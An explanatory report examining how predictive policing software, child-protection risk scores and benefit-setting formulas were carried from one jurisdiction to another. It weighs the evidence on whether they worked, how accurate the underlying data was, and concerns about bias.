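Kent was the first force in England and Wales to adopt PredPol's software. PredPol had set up a British company four months before Kent's trial began, according to Statewatch's *Predictive policing comes to the UK*. The BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software* reports that street violence fell by 6% during a four-month trial in Medway, in the north of the county, and that the force extended the software to all of Kent in April 2013. The article mentions no comparison area, so the fall could have been an ordinary fluctuation. The Medway result also concerned violence, while the Los Angeles trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

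Crime in Kent then rose in the software's first year, which the police blamed on officers not knowing how to use it. Changes in recording also raised the figures. *Kent PEEL 2014* (2014), a report by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, found that recorded crime in Kent had risen faster over four years than elsewhere in England and Wales, mainly because the force had brought its recording into line with national standards. Recorded crime rose another 34.7% in the year to March 2018, again partly because of better recording, according to *Kent PEEL 2018*. A simple before-and-after comparison could not have separated the effect of a patrol map from changes of that size.

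Kent let its £100,000-a-year PredPol contract end in March 2018. KentOnline reports that a review of cost and effectiveness contributed to the decision. Superintendent John Phillips said the software had a good record of predicting where crimes were likely, but it was harder to show that the force had used the information to reduce crime. He also cited a new policing model centred on victims and witnesses. The chairman of the Kent Police Federation, which represents officers, had found the software really useful while working as a neighbourhood inspector, but said officers now had less time for it. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, described Kent as a "customer on pause".

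### London's commercial products and in-house forecast

By late 2014 the Metropolitan Police was trying three commercial systems, each in two London boroughs, while the other 26 boroughs used MBR, a forecast by the force's own analysts. For each 250-metre square, the analysts add up points for recent crimes, then highlight the ten squares with the highest totals. A crime from the past week counts three times as much as one from three weeks ago, and a crime from the week in between counts twice as much. Crimes near the square count for more than distant ones.

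Bryant and colleagues at Canterbury Christ Church University tested all four systems in Reading and Slough, two towns west of London where predictive patrols had not yet begun. For twelve weeks in early 2015, each system forecast burglary, robbery, theft from the person and theft from vehicles for every eight-hour shift. The forecast boxes for each crime could cover only about 0.31 square kilometres per town.

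The systems predicted between 8.7% and 17.7% of the crimes in Reading, and between 4.0% and 10.1% in Slough. In Reading, only the best and worst systems differed by more than chance would explain, and in Slough the systems' ranking was not consistent. Results depended more on the town than on the product. Thefts from the person in Reading clustered around one shopping area and were fairly easy for all four systems to predict, while thefts from vehicles in Slough were scattered.

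The evaluation doesn't name the systems because the vendors had signed non-disclosure agreements, so readers can't tell whether the in-house forecast beat the commercial ones. It is based on 748 crimes, and Bryant and colleagues had considerable doubts about its reliability. Still, no product stood out enough to be an obvious purchase. Bryant and colleagues advised the force to weigh any gain in accuracy against the cost, and thought that an algorithm built for one force would very likely need refining for another.

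In a 2015 survey of officers with about 100 responses, 56% judged the maps inaccurate or no more accurate than what they had used before. In earlier interviews and questionnaires, officers often complained that the boxes either covered places they already considered trouble spots or sent them to places where little happened.

### Montevideo and Baden-Württemberg

Uruguay tested an imported product against local staff more directly. Its interior ministry bought a PredPol licence in late 2013, according to Eticas Foundation. A randomised trial in Montevideo, the capital, gave half the police precincts PredPol's forecasts and left the other half with local crime analysts. Crime did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the analysts were better value. The trial could have missed a small benefit, because it was likely to detect only effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation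 or more.

A separate experiment in the city randomly sent a specially trained unit to some target areas and ordinary officers to others. The trained unit spent 20% more time in its assigned places, and robberies fell by 30% relative to the comparison group, though only during high-crime shifts. This suggests better patrolling could do more than a different map. Presentation slides published by CAF (2015), a Latin American development bank, list weaknesses in the city's policing that no forecasting product would fix, including patchy digital records and no system for tracking where officers were.

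Police in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, began a trial of PRECOBS in October 2015. The German software was already in use in parts of Bavaria and Switzerland. It predicts "near repeats", burglaries that follow soon after an earlier one and close to it. When it raised an alert, police stepped up patrols within 500 metres of the first burglary for about a week. Burglary had been rising for years before the trial, but from about 2015 it fell sharply across Germany and Europe. Gerstner and Dohse (2023), in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*, conclude that this fall made the software hard to assess.

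Their second evaluation, in 2017–18, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which alerts to pass to local police and which to withhold. Withheld alerts were followed by an average of 0.42 burglaries. After adjustment for factors such as distance from a main road, an alert that police acted on led to about 0.29 fewer. Without the adjustment, the differences were not statistically significant, and for alerts that an operator had added by hand, the difference was in the opposite direction, towards more burglaries.

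Police in Stuttgart spent about 79 hours on each alert, or roughly 270 hours for every burglary prevented if the average effect held there. Rural areas gained little because few of their burglaries fell in the zones where the software could make forecasts. In the first trial, only three of the 69 burglaries (4%) in the rural district of Calw fell in these zones, compared with 64% in the city of Karlsruhe.

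### Hagerstown and Plainfield

Software that predicts where and when crimes will happen depends on the address and time in each crime report. In Hagerstown, a small American city, a study commissioned by the police found that "crimes reported at a police station had skewed the data and predictions". The force cancelled the service, which cost $15,000 a year, in 2018, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. This could happen with a model like PredPol's if clerks enter the station's address for everyone who walks in to report a theft. The station's own box on the map would then build up a high background rate and keep being marked as a likely crime location. A force that takes most reports by telephone could run the same software without this problem.

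Some address errors are hard to spot. Bryant and colleagues cite a study in the English West Midlands in which only 31% of robberies had the correct location on record. The average error was 193 metres, which is longer than the side of a PredPol box. Times are uncertain too. In the Reading and Slough data, only 36% of thefts from vehicles could be placed within a single shift, because owners often discover the theft hours later. *The ‘uberization of policing’* (Sandhu and Fussey, 2020) found that British officers who tried predictive software knew about such problems, which made many of them sceptical of its forecasts.

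Police records also depend on which victims report crimes. American surveys find that fewer than half of crimes reach the police, and that Black, Latino and lower-income victims are more likely to report than white and richer ones. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that PredPol's forecasts for American cities concentrated on neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. Some whiter, better-off areas went years without a forecast. Differences in reporting and differences in crime could each account for part of this pattern, but the software can't separate the two using its three inputs.

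The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, with reported crimes. Fewer than 100 forecasts matched, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate for burglary was 0.1%.

The low number of reported crimes explains much of this. The software issued about 80 forecasts a day, but the police never received more than 22 crime reports of any type in one day. Even if every reported crime had matched a different forecast, nearly three-quarters of the forecasts would have been wrong on the busiest day. Police in Elgin, Illinois, had a similar experience and complained to the company, which warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

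The Los Angeles figures also make Plainfield's result look less like a local failure. In the Southwest division test, the software placed about 4,680 boxes and correctly predicted 46 crimes, so at most 1% of its boxes were right. The comparison is rough, because a Los Angeles box counted as a success if any of three types of crime occurred in it, while each Plainfield forecast was for one type. But a police force that expected most boxes to contain a crime would have been disappointed in either place.

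### Whether the software worked in Los Angeles

In the Los Angeles field trial, a random draw decided each day whether officers patrolled boxes chosen by the software or by analysts. The trial covered 510 days in three divisions. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the software cut crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week in each division, while patrols using the analysts' boxes had no significant effect.

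The 7.4% comes from a regression of each day's crime on the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not from a comparison of the two kinds of day. Nobody randomised those minutes. Officers visited boxes in the time left over from answering calls, so a quiet day could have both more patrolling and less crime, whatever was on the map. The estimated effect per minute was twice as large for the software as for the analysts, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

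The paper's counts allow a simpler comparison. Foothill had 346 crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the software and 8.9 with the analysts. The trial was probably too short to detect a benefit of the size claimed, so these figures don't show that the software failed. But they mean that the claim that it cut crime in its home jurisdiction depends on the other, weaker comparison.

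Los Angeles's own police watchdog could not tell whether PredPol had helped to reduce crime either. Its internal audit in March 2019 found too little data, according to Sinister Security's *Police Departments Begin Dumping Faulty Pre-Crime A.I. Programs* (2019), a blog post that reprints press coverage. Kent's superintendent had said much the same a few months earlier. Buyers closer to Los Angeles were also dissatisfied. The defence lawyers' report lists three Californian cities that dropped the product: Palo Alto got no value from it in three years, Mountain View spent more than $60,000 for mixed results, and Milpitas left a three-year contract after one year.

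The evidence suggests that the software forecast crime somewhat better than analysts did in both Los Angeles and Kent, but nobody had established its effect on crime in either place. It would therefore be wrong to count Kent or Plainfield as a case of a tool that worked in its original jurisdiction and failed after being moved.

### The case for the software

Some police leaders defended the software. Michel Moore, the Los Angeles police chief, said PredPol was more accurate than human analysts at picking out likely hot spots, according to Sinister Security's *Pre-Crime AI* (2019). The silent tests support Moore on that point. Essex Police credited PredPol with helping to cut house burglaries by almost 10% in ten months, according to Jacques's *Predictive policing cuts burglary rates* (2014). Bavaria's interior minister called the PRECOBS trial a success. Burglaries in Munich had fallen by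 29%, and by 42% in the forecast areas that police patrolled most heavily, according to the Bavarian State Government's *Herrmann berichet über Erfahrungen des Precobs-Tests in München und Mittelfranken* (2015).

None of these falls was measured against a randomised comparison group, and the Stuttgart experience shows that burglary could drop quickly for other reasons. The gap between Munich's patrolled areas and the rest of the city is better evidence than the citywide figure. But police chose those areas because burglary had just risen there, and after such a rise it tends to fall anyway.

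Other support was anecdotal. *Predictive technology gives Kent Police visible presence in community policing* (Jacques, 2013) describes a day of action in Kent that led to almost 20 arrests. In Medway, the software sent officers to an unfamiliar area, where they found a mother and child who had both just been sexually assaulted. The officers later arrested a suspect nearby. On the company's website, a Plainfield sergeant praised a forecast location ten feet from a robbery, but a captain in the same force told The Markup that the police had hardly used the software, if at all.

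Supporters can also argue that forecasts look less accurate than they are because patrols deter the predicted crimes. In the Southwest division, the share of crimes inside the software's boxes fell from 4.7% to 3.9% when officers patrolled them, although a drop that small could be chance. Deterrence can't explain the poor record of the Plainfield forecasts, since police there visited only 129 of the 23,760 locations.

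After the Los Angeles audit, MacDonald took a different line, saying that PredPol supplied a set of tools and that it was virtually impossible to attribute a rise or fall in crime to any one thing. He added that he would have been suspicious of an audit that found the software had reduced crime. This is a fair point about crime statistics, but it leaves a police force unable to tell whether its subscription is worth renewing.

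PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which runs the ShotSpotter gunshot microphones, took on Geolitica's engineers and customers but did not buy its crime-prediction code.

### Avon and Somerset, and the plan to spread tested tools

British forces have also built their own predictive models, including at least 23 created by Avon and Somerset Police in south-west England. In 2026 Wilding and Burgess reported in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that staff at Bristol City Council, in the same region, had stopped trusting two of these models, which scored children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation.

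Both models at first combined police records with council data such as school absence and housing. The police then wanted to score children in all five council areas they cover. Talks about sharing data with the other councils stalled, so the force dropped Bristol's council data and used only police records. The models still had data on victims and perpetrators of recorded crime, but little of the social data they had relied on. Council staff noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the lists. One pointed out that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below burglars.

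By June 2023 the council had abandoned both models. To make the scores usable elsewhere, the police had limited them to data available everywhere, which made them worse in Bristol, where they had started. It is uncertain how useful the scores were before this change, since the former head of the project said that staff had already known most of what was in the output.

The investigation also obtained performance data from 2017 to 2024 for 13 of the force's risk models, and the auditing firm Eticas reviewed the data. Most models had low precision, meaning that a high proportion of the people they flagged were false alarms. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people that a burglary model rated high risk went on to offend. The force replied that it had never deployed that model and that an automated process had kept scoring an old file. Another model is still in use in an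 app for managing offenders. About three-quarters of the people it flags do offend, but it finds only a third of all those who will.

Andy Marsh, who led Avon and Somerset Police while it built many of these models, now runs the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales. The college is examining about 100 AI tools that forces already use, including some for predictive policing. Marsh wants to evaluate them rigorously and then spread the ones that work "like wildfire through policing". That would be an improvement on how PredPol reached Kent. But a good result in one force may depend on data that the next force doesn't hold, and someone has to be able to check for this. When the research organisation Social Finance reviewed Bristol's models in 2023, it could find neither the source code nor a list of the variables.

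## Child-protection risk models adopted elsewhere, 2012–2026

Predictive models for child protection have spread in two ways. Eckerd, a non-profit in Florida, sold a packaged tool called Rapid Safety Feedback, which agencies in at least ten other states adopted or tried. Illinois dropped it after about two years. Academics who had begun in New Zealand instead built a new model from local records for each government that hired them. The academics' models have better evidence behind them, but they mostly predict what child-protection agencies will do rather than whether children will be harmed.

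### Rapid Safety Feedback in Florida

Eckerd took over child welfare services in Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, in 2012. Under the previous contractor, nine children had died of abuse in less than three years. Eckerd Kids, as it was then called, studied 1,500 open cases of abused or neglected children and drew up a profile of those most likely to end in death or serious injury. These cases typically involved a child under three, a parent's partner in the home, substance abuse and a history of domestic violence. According to GCN (2016), a trade publication on government technology, the profile contained 15 facts.

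Software from Mindshare Technology, a Tampa company, searched the case files for children who fitted the profile. Quality specialists reviewed each flagged file, met the family's case managers and agreed on what had to happen next. Eckerd was therefore selling both a score and a way to supervise caseworkers. It quoted about $200,000 to set up the system in a new jurisdiction and $90,000 a year to run it.

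Eckerd told Congress in 2016 that no child in its Hillsborough programme had died of maltreatment in the three years after the tool's introduction. A federal commission on child abuse deaths called the approach innovative and suggested that states draw on it. Richard Wexler, who runs a group critical of child removals, replied that no evidence linked the improvement to the software. Florida had changed its guidance on which deaths to label as maltreatment, and several new caseworkers had joined.

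The number of deaths is also too small to tell much. If the county averaged two such deaths every three years, about one three-year period in seven would have none by chance. Eckerd had started from an exceptionally bad period, and a better one would probably have followed whatever Eckerd did.

Even the claim of no deaths is open to dispute. *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (Sunshine State News, 2017) reports that the Chicago Tribune found that at least five children died under Eckerd's supervision in 2015 and 2016. Eckerd replied that four of the deaths were from natural causes or accidents related to unsafe sleep. The fifth was an alleged homicide in foster care, and that child had never had a Rapid Safety Feedback assessment.

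Eckerd's other results concerned its staff. For example, case managers improved by 36% at sharing critical information with outside services and by 22% in their contacts with families. These figures suggest that coaching changed how people worked, but they don't measure whether the software picked out the right children.

### Illinois, 2015–2017

George Sheldon, who ran Florida's child welfare department until 2011, became director of the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) in 2015 and made Rapid Safety Feedback central to his reforms. Eckerd got the contract without competing for it. State inspectors later concluded that Sheldon and the department had committed mismanagement by classifying the deal as a grant, which avoided the bidding rules.

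The software gave a score from 1 to 100 to each child who was the subject of an abuse allegation on the state's hotline. DCFS publicly described the score as the child's risk of death or severe injury over the next two years. The Tribune obtained the department's data and found that more than 4,100 children had scored 90 or above, shown as a probability of at least 90%, and that the software had given 369 children, all under nine, a probability of 100%.

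Several children died without having received a high risk score. One was Semaj Crosby, aged 17 months, who was found dead under a couch in her home in April 2017 after at least ten DCFS investigations. Itachi Boyle, aged 22 months, died a month later after eight investigations. In December 2017 Beverly Walker, Sheldon's successor, ended the $366,000 programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017).

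Taken literally, the scores were not credible. If 4,100 children each had at least a 90% chance of death or severe injury within two years, about 3,700 of them would die or be severely injured in that time. The Illinois inspector general's office counted 108 deaths that met its criteria for review in the year to June 2017, including accidents and natural deaths among children whose families had recent contact with the department. For the scores to be accurate, thousands more children would have had to be severely injured.

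Eckerd Connects, as the organisation was later called, replied that a score showed how closely a child matched the historical cases, not the chance that the child would die. It admitted that the wording on the department's portal had been confusing and said it had corrected the wording at once. A spokesman added that the 4,100 cases were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 the software had analysed over two years.

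The difference between similarity and probability matters a great deal when the base rate is very low. If 300 of 150,000 children will die or suffer severe injury, and the profile fits 80% of them but only 2.5% of the others, it will flag 240 children who come to harm and about 3,740 who don't. The tool would be doing well, because the profile is 32 times as common among the victims, but a flagged child would have only a 6% chance of serious harm. A caseworker who took a similarity score of 90% for a probability would be badly misled.

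These numbers are invented, so they don't show that the Illinois tool ranked children well. They do show that a ranking can be useful despite a huge number of false alarms. Eckerd's defence is therefore reasonable within limits, but it amounts to saying that the software printed the wrong kind of number.

The two deaths don't settle the question either, since any tool will miss some events this rare. To test the software, Walker and Eckerd needed to compare the percentage of badly harmed children it had flagged with the percentage of all children it had flagged. Neither gave that comparison when the programme ended. Walker had a good reason to stop paying for a tool without evidence that it worked, but her statement that it predicted none of the bad cases was based on the examples that reached the director's office.

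### What moved to Illinois

Rapid Safety Feedback was a product, but Illinois did not necessarily receive Florida's weights with it. Eckerd said in 2016 that it was working with Illinois and four other states to "custom-tailor" the model. In its reply to the Tribune, Eckerd said the method found patterns in past deaths and severe maltreatment and applied them to current cases. It is unclear from either statement whether the past cases came from Florida, Illinois or both.

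The clearest evidence of how the product works is New Hampshire's contract (New Hampshire Department of Health and Human Services, 2022). Under it, the model runs on data that the state supplies, and Mindshare updates it periodically with new casework. Mindshare also changed the target. The New Hampshire model predicts death or serious injury within 12 months of an earlier report, whereas the Illinois scores covered two years.

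Illinois certainly took on the general design, which consisted of a profile of fatal cases, daily searches of the case files, a quick review of flagged cases and a coaching programme. Parts of the profile probably applied there too, since a toddler living with a parent's violent partner is at risk in any state. The failure in Illinois is therefore poor evidence that weights from one state don't work in another. There is better evidence that the design depended on records and working habits that Illinois did not have.

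### Illinois's records and caseworkers

The software could only search what DCFS had stored. For many children, those records did not link an investigation to earlier ones about siblings or other adults in the same home. A baby's file might not show that the mother's boyfriend had hurt a child in another family, or that an older brother had been the subject of three investigations. Eckerd's profile included abuse across generations, which is lost when a system files each child separately.

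State rules made the gaps in the records larger. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) reports that regulations forced the department to erase allegations that investigators had classed as unfounded. An unfounded allegation may be false, or the investigator may have been unable to prove it. The software could therefore treat a baby whose family had been through six such investigations as having no history. A tool that relies on past reports would miss some of the families reported to the department most often.

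The Tribune also found data-entry errors throughout the records in two of the fatal cases, and DCFS acknowledged multiple errors in the data it had sent to Eckerd. Eckerd believed accurate data would have produced different results. That may be true, but errors are normal in child welfare records, and a vendor that sells to many states should expect them. Testing the software on closed Illinois cases would have shown how often it missed children the department already knew had died.

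After ending the programme, DCFS set out to change how it linked investigations and considered asking legislators to let it keep unproven allegations. Both changes would also help human investigators. Re-fitting the model can't make up for old allegations that the law requires DCFS to erase. But erasing them also protects wrongly accused parents, and a state might reasonably prefer that protection to a more accurate score.

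In Illinois, the alerts also went to front-line caseworkers with no training in the system, who found them alarming and overwhelming. Eckerd had wanted trained supervisors to read the scores and decide which files needed urgent attention. The 4,100 flagged children averaged about 40 a week statewide over two years. A central team of reviewers might have handled that number, but a caseworker with too many families could do little with a message that a child was almost certain to die.

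The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018) describes how DCFS passed some of these families to private agencies that supervised children living at home, under contracts that did not allow the agencies to refuse a case. Some cases had been assigned a 99% probability of death or serious injury. DCFS provided no extra money for them, and after the first month its contract covered only one in-person visit a month. The agencies' front-line workers earned an average of $16 to $17 an hour.

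The inspector general, Denise Kane, argued that such a score should have led someone to ask whether the child was safe at home, however accurate the tool was. Eckerd ran the services in Hillsborough and could order a review itself, but in Illinois it supplied scores to a department that had no agreed response to them.

Walker kept one part of the package, the team of 15 staff and three supervisors whom Eckerd had trained in case analysis. The team then reviewed about 2,700 families receiving services at home, starting with those at highest risk.

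### Other states that bought the tool

At the time of the Illinois decision, Eckerd listed seven other states with variants of the tool: Ohio, Indiana, Maine, Louisiana, Tennessee, Connecticut and Oklahoma. The Chronicle of Social Change reported that Florida had also adopted it statewide.

New Hampshire started using the tool in May 2018, five months after Illinois stopped. In its renewal request, the New Hampshire Department of Health and Human Services (2021) called the early results promising and cited a strong correlation between the tool's output and the rate at which investigators confirmed abuse, but gave no figure. Such a correlation is hard to interpret. Flagged cases get extra review and coaching, so investigators may confirm more abuse in them partly because they look harder.

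The department itself could not have checked the model. The journalist Todd Feathers asked for validation studies and accuracy measures such as the AUC in a public-records request, *Child welfare predictive analytics systems* (Feathers, 2021). The department's lawyer replied that the department had few relevant documents and did not know how the program worked, because the model was proprietary.

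New Hampshire then dropped Eckerd but kept the software, buying it directly from Mindshare for $54,000 a year, half what it had been paying Eckerd. The New Hampshire Department of Health and Human Services (2024) extended that contract to June 2026, saying it knew of no viable alternative. The department's need was real, but the lack of an identical substitute is true of any proprietary product.

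Maine used the same argument in 2019, when its *Waiver of Competitive Bidding Request Form* justified a two-year, $222,000 contract without competition on the grounds that the tool was proprietary and only Eckerd could supply it. The state considered the price fair because Eckerd charged other states the same rates. When Feathers asked for its risk scores in July 2021, Maine replied that it no longer used the model and had no access to the data. A state that contracts for a risk model in this way can lose the means of evaluating it when the contract ends.

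Eckerd also stopped running services in Hillsborough County, which it had offered as its model. WUSF's *DCF and Eckerd Connects are ending child welfare contracts* (2021) reports that Eckerd gave up its contract there, and that Florida refused to renew Eckerd's contracts in two neighbouring counties, alleging that it had put children's health and safety at risk. Eckerd blamed a lack of funding. The dispute was about foster care services and doesn't show whether the software worked.

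### From New Zealand to Pittsburgh

In New Zealand, the economist Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues published a model in 2013 that used the records of about 58,000 children whose families had received state benefits before the child turned two. It combined 132 variables to predict whether officials would confirm maltreatment by the age of five, with an AUC of 0.76. Of the 10% of children with the highest scores, 48% had confirmed maltreatment by that age.

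New Zealand's government planned to test the model by scoring about 60,000 children born in 2015 and following them, without acting on the scores, to see how accurate the predictions were. Anne Tolley, the social development minister, stopped the study, writing on the proposal that these were children, not lab rats. This kind of test is the cleanest way to measure accuracy because nobody's actions can change the result, but it also means watching families the model rates as dangerous and doing nothing, which Tolley would not accept.

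Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hired Vaithianathan and the American social work researcher Emily Putnam-Hornstein to build a model for its child abuse hotline. They reused their method but fitted new weights to the county's data. Allegheny had an unusual advantage in its data warehouse, which already linked child welfare records with those on jail, mental health treatment and public benefits. The county had spent years linking records like the investigations that Illinois could not connect.

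The researchers first compared past decisions with what their model would have predicted. Call screeners had sent investigators to 48% of the families the model ranked lowest-risk and had turned away 27% of those it ranked highest-risk. Between 2010 and 2014 the county received 18 calls about children whom a parent later killed or gravely injured, and the screeners closed eight of them without an investigation. These findings made a good case for giving screeners more information, though the first comparison relied on the model's own ranking of risk.

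The Allegheny Family Screening Tool went into use in August 2016. It shows the call screener a score from 1 to 20 for the family, alongside what the caller has said. According to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the county introduced a second version with different data sources in December 2018. This version predicted only placement in foster care, whereas the first had also predicted further reports about the child.

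Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh found that a technical fault had given screeners some incorrect scores, even though the model was fitted locally. Screeners were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, apparently because they had other information about the family. Caseworkers in Illinois also had other information, but they were told that the score was the probability of a child's death, and no one explained how much weight to give it.

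### Why the recorded outcome matters

Rapid Safety Feedback and the Allegheny tool take opposite approaches to the rarity of child deaths and severe injuries. Eckerd tried to predict these outcomes because officials most want to prevent them, but a single jurisdiction has too few cases to train or check a model. Allegheny had 18 in five years, too few to support a model with dozens of variables.

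The Allegheny team therefore used outcomes that happen often. FREOPP (2026), an American think tank that supports these models, says in an explainer for states that developers usually choose outcomes common enough to measure reliably and treat them as markers of something else. Foster placement is one such marker. It happens often enough to predict well, and a court normally has to approve it.

Levy and colleagues pointed out that placement also depends on the agency. Suppose parents behave identically in two counties, but one removes 10% of the children it investigates and the other, with more services for families at home, removes 5%. If each county uses a well-calibrated model, the same child's predicted risk of removal will be about twice as high in the first county as in the second. Both scores can accurately predict what the local agency will do without showing which agency is judging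 the danger correctly.

Models that predict new reports can also be wrong because they count a hostile relative's repeated calls about a family as risk. Allegheny reduced this problem in 2018 when it stopped predicting new reports, but earlier reports can still affect a family's score.

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks raised another objection in *Automating Inequality* (2018). The county's data warehouse holds records of people who use public services, so parents who get drug treatment at a public clinic appear in it, while parents who pay a private clinic usually don't. Eubanks argued that the tool therefore mistakes poverty for bad parenting. The county's defenders reply that hotline staff could already look up most of these records by hand, and that the tool at least weighs them consistently.

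Researchers can test the objection by using an outcome that the agency does not control. In a 2020 study, Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the Allegheny scores to hospital records. Children in the highest-risk group had been treated for injuries roughly three times as often as those in the low-risk group. Rates of cancer, which the researchers used as a check because maltreatment does not cause it, were about the same in both groups. So the score is related to real harm, at least in Allegheny, but this doesn't prove that it measures harm equally well for rich and poor families. A county that copies the design would need its own hospital data to repeat the test.

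### Evaluations in Pennsylvania and Colorado

Allegheny commissioned an independent evaluation from Stanford University researchers, who compared hotline decisions before and after the tool was introduced in August 2016. Afterward, screeners were somewhat better at identifying children who turned out to need further help, and they did not send out more investigators overall. The gap in case-opening rates between Black and white children narrowed. The researchers found no evidence that screeners had become more consistent with each other, one of the tool's main purposes.

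The before-and-after design has the same weakness as Kent's crime figures. The evaluation also measured the agency's actions rather than injuries, and did not separate the tool's effect from the screeners'. Carnegie Mellon researchers later estimated that if the county had followed the score alone, the rate of investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Workers overruled the score in ways that reduced the actual gap to 9 points.

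This finding has made both critics and supporters of the models uneasy. Critics see a biased score that staff had to correct. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a blog post generally favourable to the models, says early research shows that they can identify the children at highest risk while reducing racial disparities, but asks whether the pressure to avoid disparities will limit how much good they can do. Because the result depends on the staff, a county adopting the model with less experienced screeners, or making the score binding, might not get Allegheny's 9 points.

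Douglas, Larimer and Arapahoe counties in Colorado have used models built with the same approach. The strongest test was a randomised trial that the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in one Colorado county. Teams deciding which reports to investigate saw the algorithm's score for a randomly chosen group of families. Children in that group had about 30% fewer hospitalisations for injuries than the other children, and racial disparities in contact with the agency narrowed.

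A random draw rules out most of the problems that affected Hillsborough's claims, and a hospital, not the agency, recorded the main outcome. How the benefit arose is less clear. Teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores, so the score may have worked by changing what they discussed. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because injuries that need hospital care are uncommon. Still, this is much better evidence than any state had for Rapid Safety Feedback. It shows that a locally fitted model, used by trained teams, can help children outside the county where the design was first shown to work.

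### Oregon and Chile

Other governments copied the design with less support. Oregon's child welfare agency introduced its own screening tool, inspired by Allegheny's, in 2018. The state stopped using it in June 2022, a few weeks after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's scores, and replaced it with a more conventional checklist. The timing suggests that criticism of Allegheny's tool influenced Oregon's decision. Oregon had fitted its tool to its own records, so any failure came from the borrowed idea rather than from weights fitted elsewhere.

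Chile's social development ministry contracted the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Santiago, working with Vaithianathan's research centre at Auckland University of Technology, to develop a proof of concept. The resulting Child Alert System (Sistema Alerta Niñez) ranks children by the risk that someone will violate their rights, a much broader category than abuse. The developers trained it on Chilean administrative records, including those on social benefits, schooling and contact with child-protection programmes.

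The ministry intended the ranking for new local children's offices, which opened as a pilot in a few municipalities. Staff were to contact high-ranked families and offer support before anyone had reported a problem. In Allegheny, by contrast, a caller has already made an allegation, and the score only helps to decide whether to investigate. Like the ministry's ranking, the New Zealand plan would have covered children about whom nobody had complained.

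The Chilean digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales objected that the system would mostly find poor families, because they apply for benefits and appear in the state's records. Eubanks made the same argument, but it has more force in Chile, because a ranking drawn from state databases can't find families the state knows little about, whereas a hotline call can bring in a family from any background. In the system's favour, it leads to an offer of help, which does less damage than an investigation, provided that families can refuse it without consequences.

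### The federal push in 2026

The US government has begun to promote such models nationally. In December 2025 the Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that funds child welfare, held a meeting with state officials and researchers. According to StateScoop, only a handful of agencies had adopted the technology by then, including some in Colorado, Los Angeles County and New York City.

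On 5 March 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) published an issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*. ACF argues that most agencies still rely on manual questionnaires with fixed questions and weights and "minimal predictive accuracy". It says automated models are more accurate and consistent, and take less work because they use information already in the case files. It lists uses from hotline screening to matching children with foster carers, and cites randomised trials and other studies as evidence that the tools could improve safety and reduce disparities.

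The brief's key points do not mention local validation. They also refer to predictive models as a single kind of tool, although the evidence differs greatly from model to model. The Colorado trial supports a model that its developers fitted to local records and introduced with training, but not the purchase of a proprietary score whose workings the state can't inspect. ACF stresses the advantage of drawing on existing case files, but this was the weak point in Illinois.

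The funding that followed is more careful. In June 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) offered states $6 million to pilot predictive analytics. Its announcement, *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, describes models "tailored to local data and needs", along with staff training, quality assurance and an evaluation of outcomes. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reports that the grants are part of the Trump administration's plans to modernise child welfare and ease a shortage of foster homes.

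A developer can fit a model to a state's records and report a good AUC for predicting foster placement without knowing whether children are safer. The Allegheny hospital study and the Colorado trial answered that question with data from outside the agency's own files, which takes money, time and permission to link data. ACF awarded the $6 million to ten jurisdictions (PeerTA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*), an average of $600,000 each, or three times what Eckerd quoted in 2016 for setting up its tool.

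## Copied benefit and care-eligibility systems, 2016–2026

Software that sets benefits or hours of care usually applies a formula to facts about the applicant. No later event shows whether the amount was right, whereas researchers can check a child-protection model's prediction against what happened. When the software fails, people get the wrong entitlement, and those who lose money or care are often the first to notice. Arkansas adopted a home-care formula from academic researchers, and Swedish municipalities copied a way of running social assistance from the town of Trelleborg. In both cases, much of the trouble came from local decisions about how to use what had been copied.

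### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

Arkansas pays for attendants who help disabled and older people at home with tasks such as washing, eating and getting out of bed. The money comes from Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which the federal government and the states fund together. Only people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home can get this help.

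Until 2013, a state nurse in Arkansas visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided the weekly hours of care, according to *ARChoices*, a guide by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who sued the state. Nurses then switched to ArPath, a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but still decided the hours. In January 2016 the state merged two older programmes into one, called ARChoices, and began using a formula to set the hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials approved the merger on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool.

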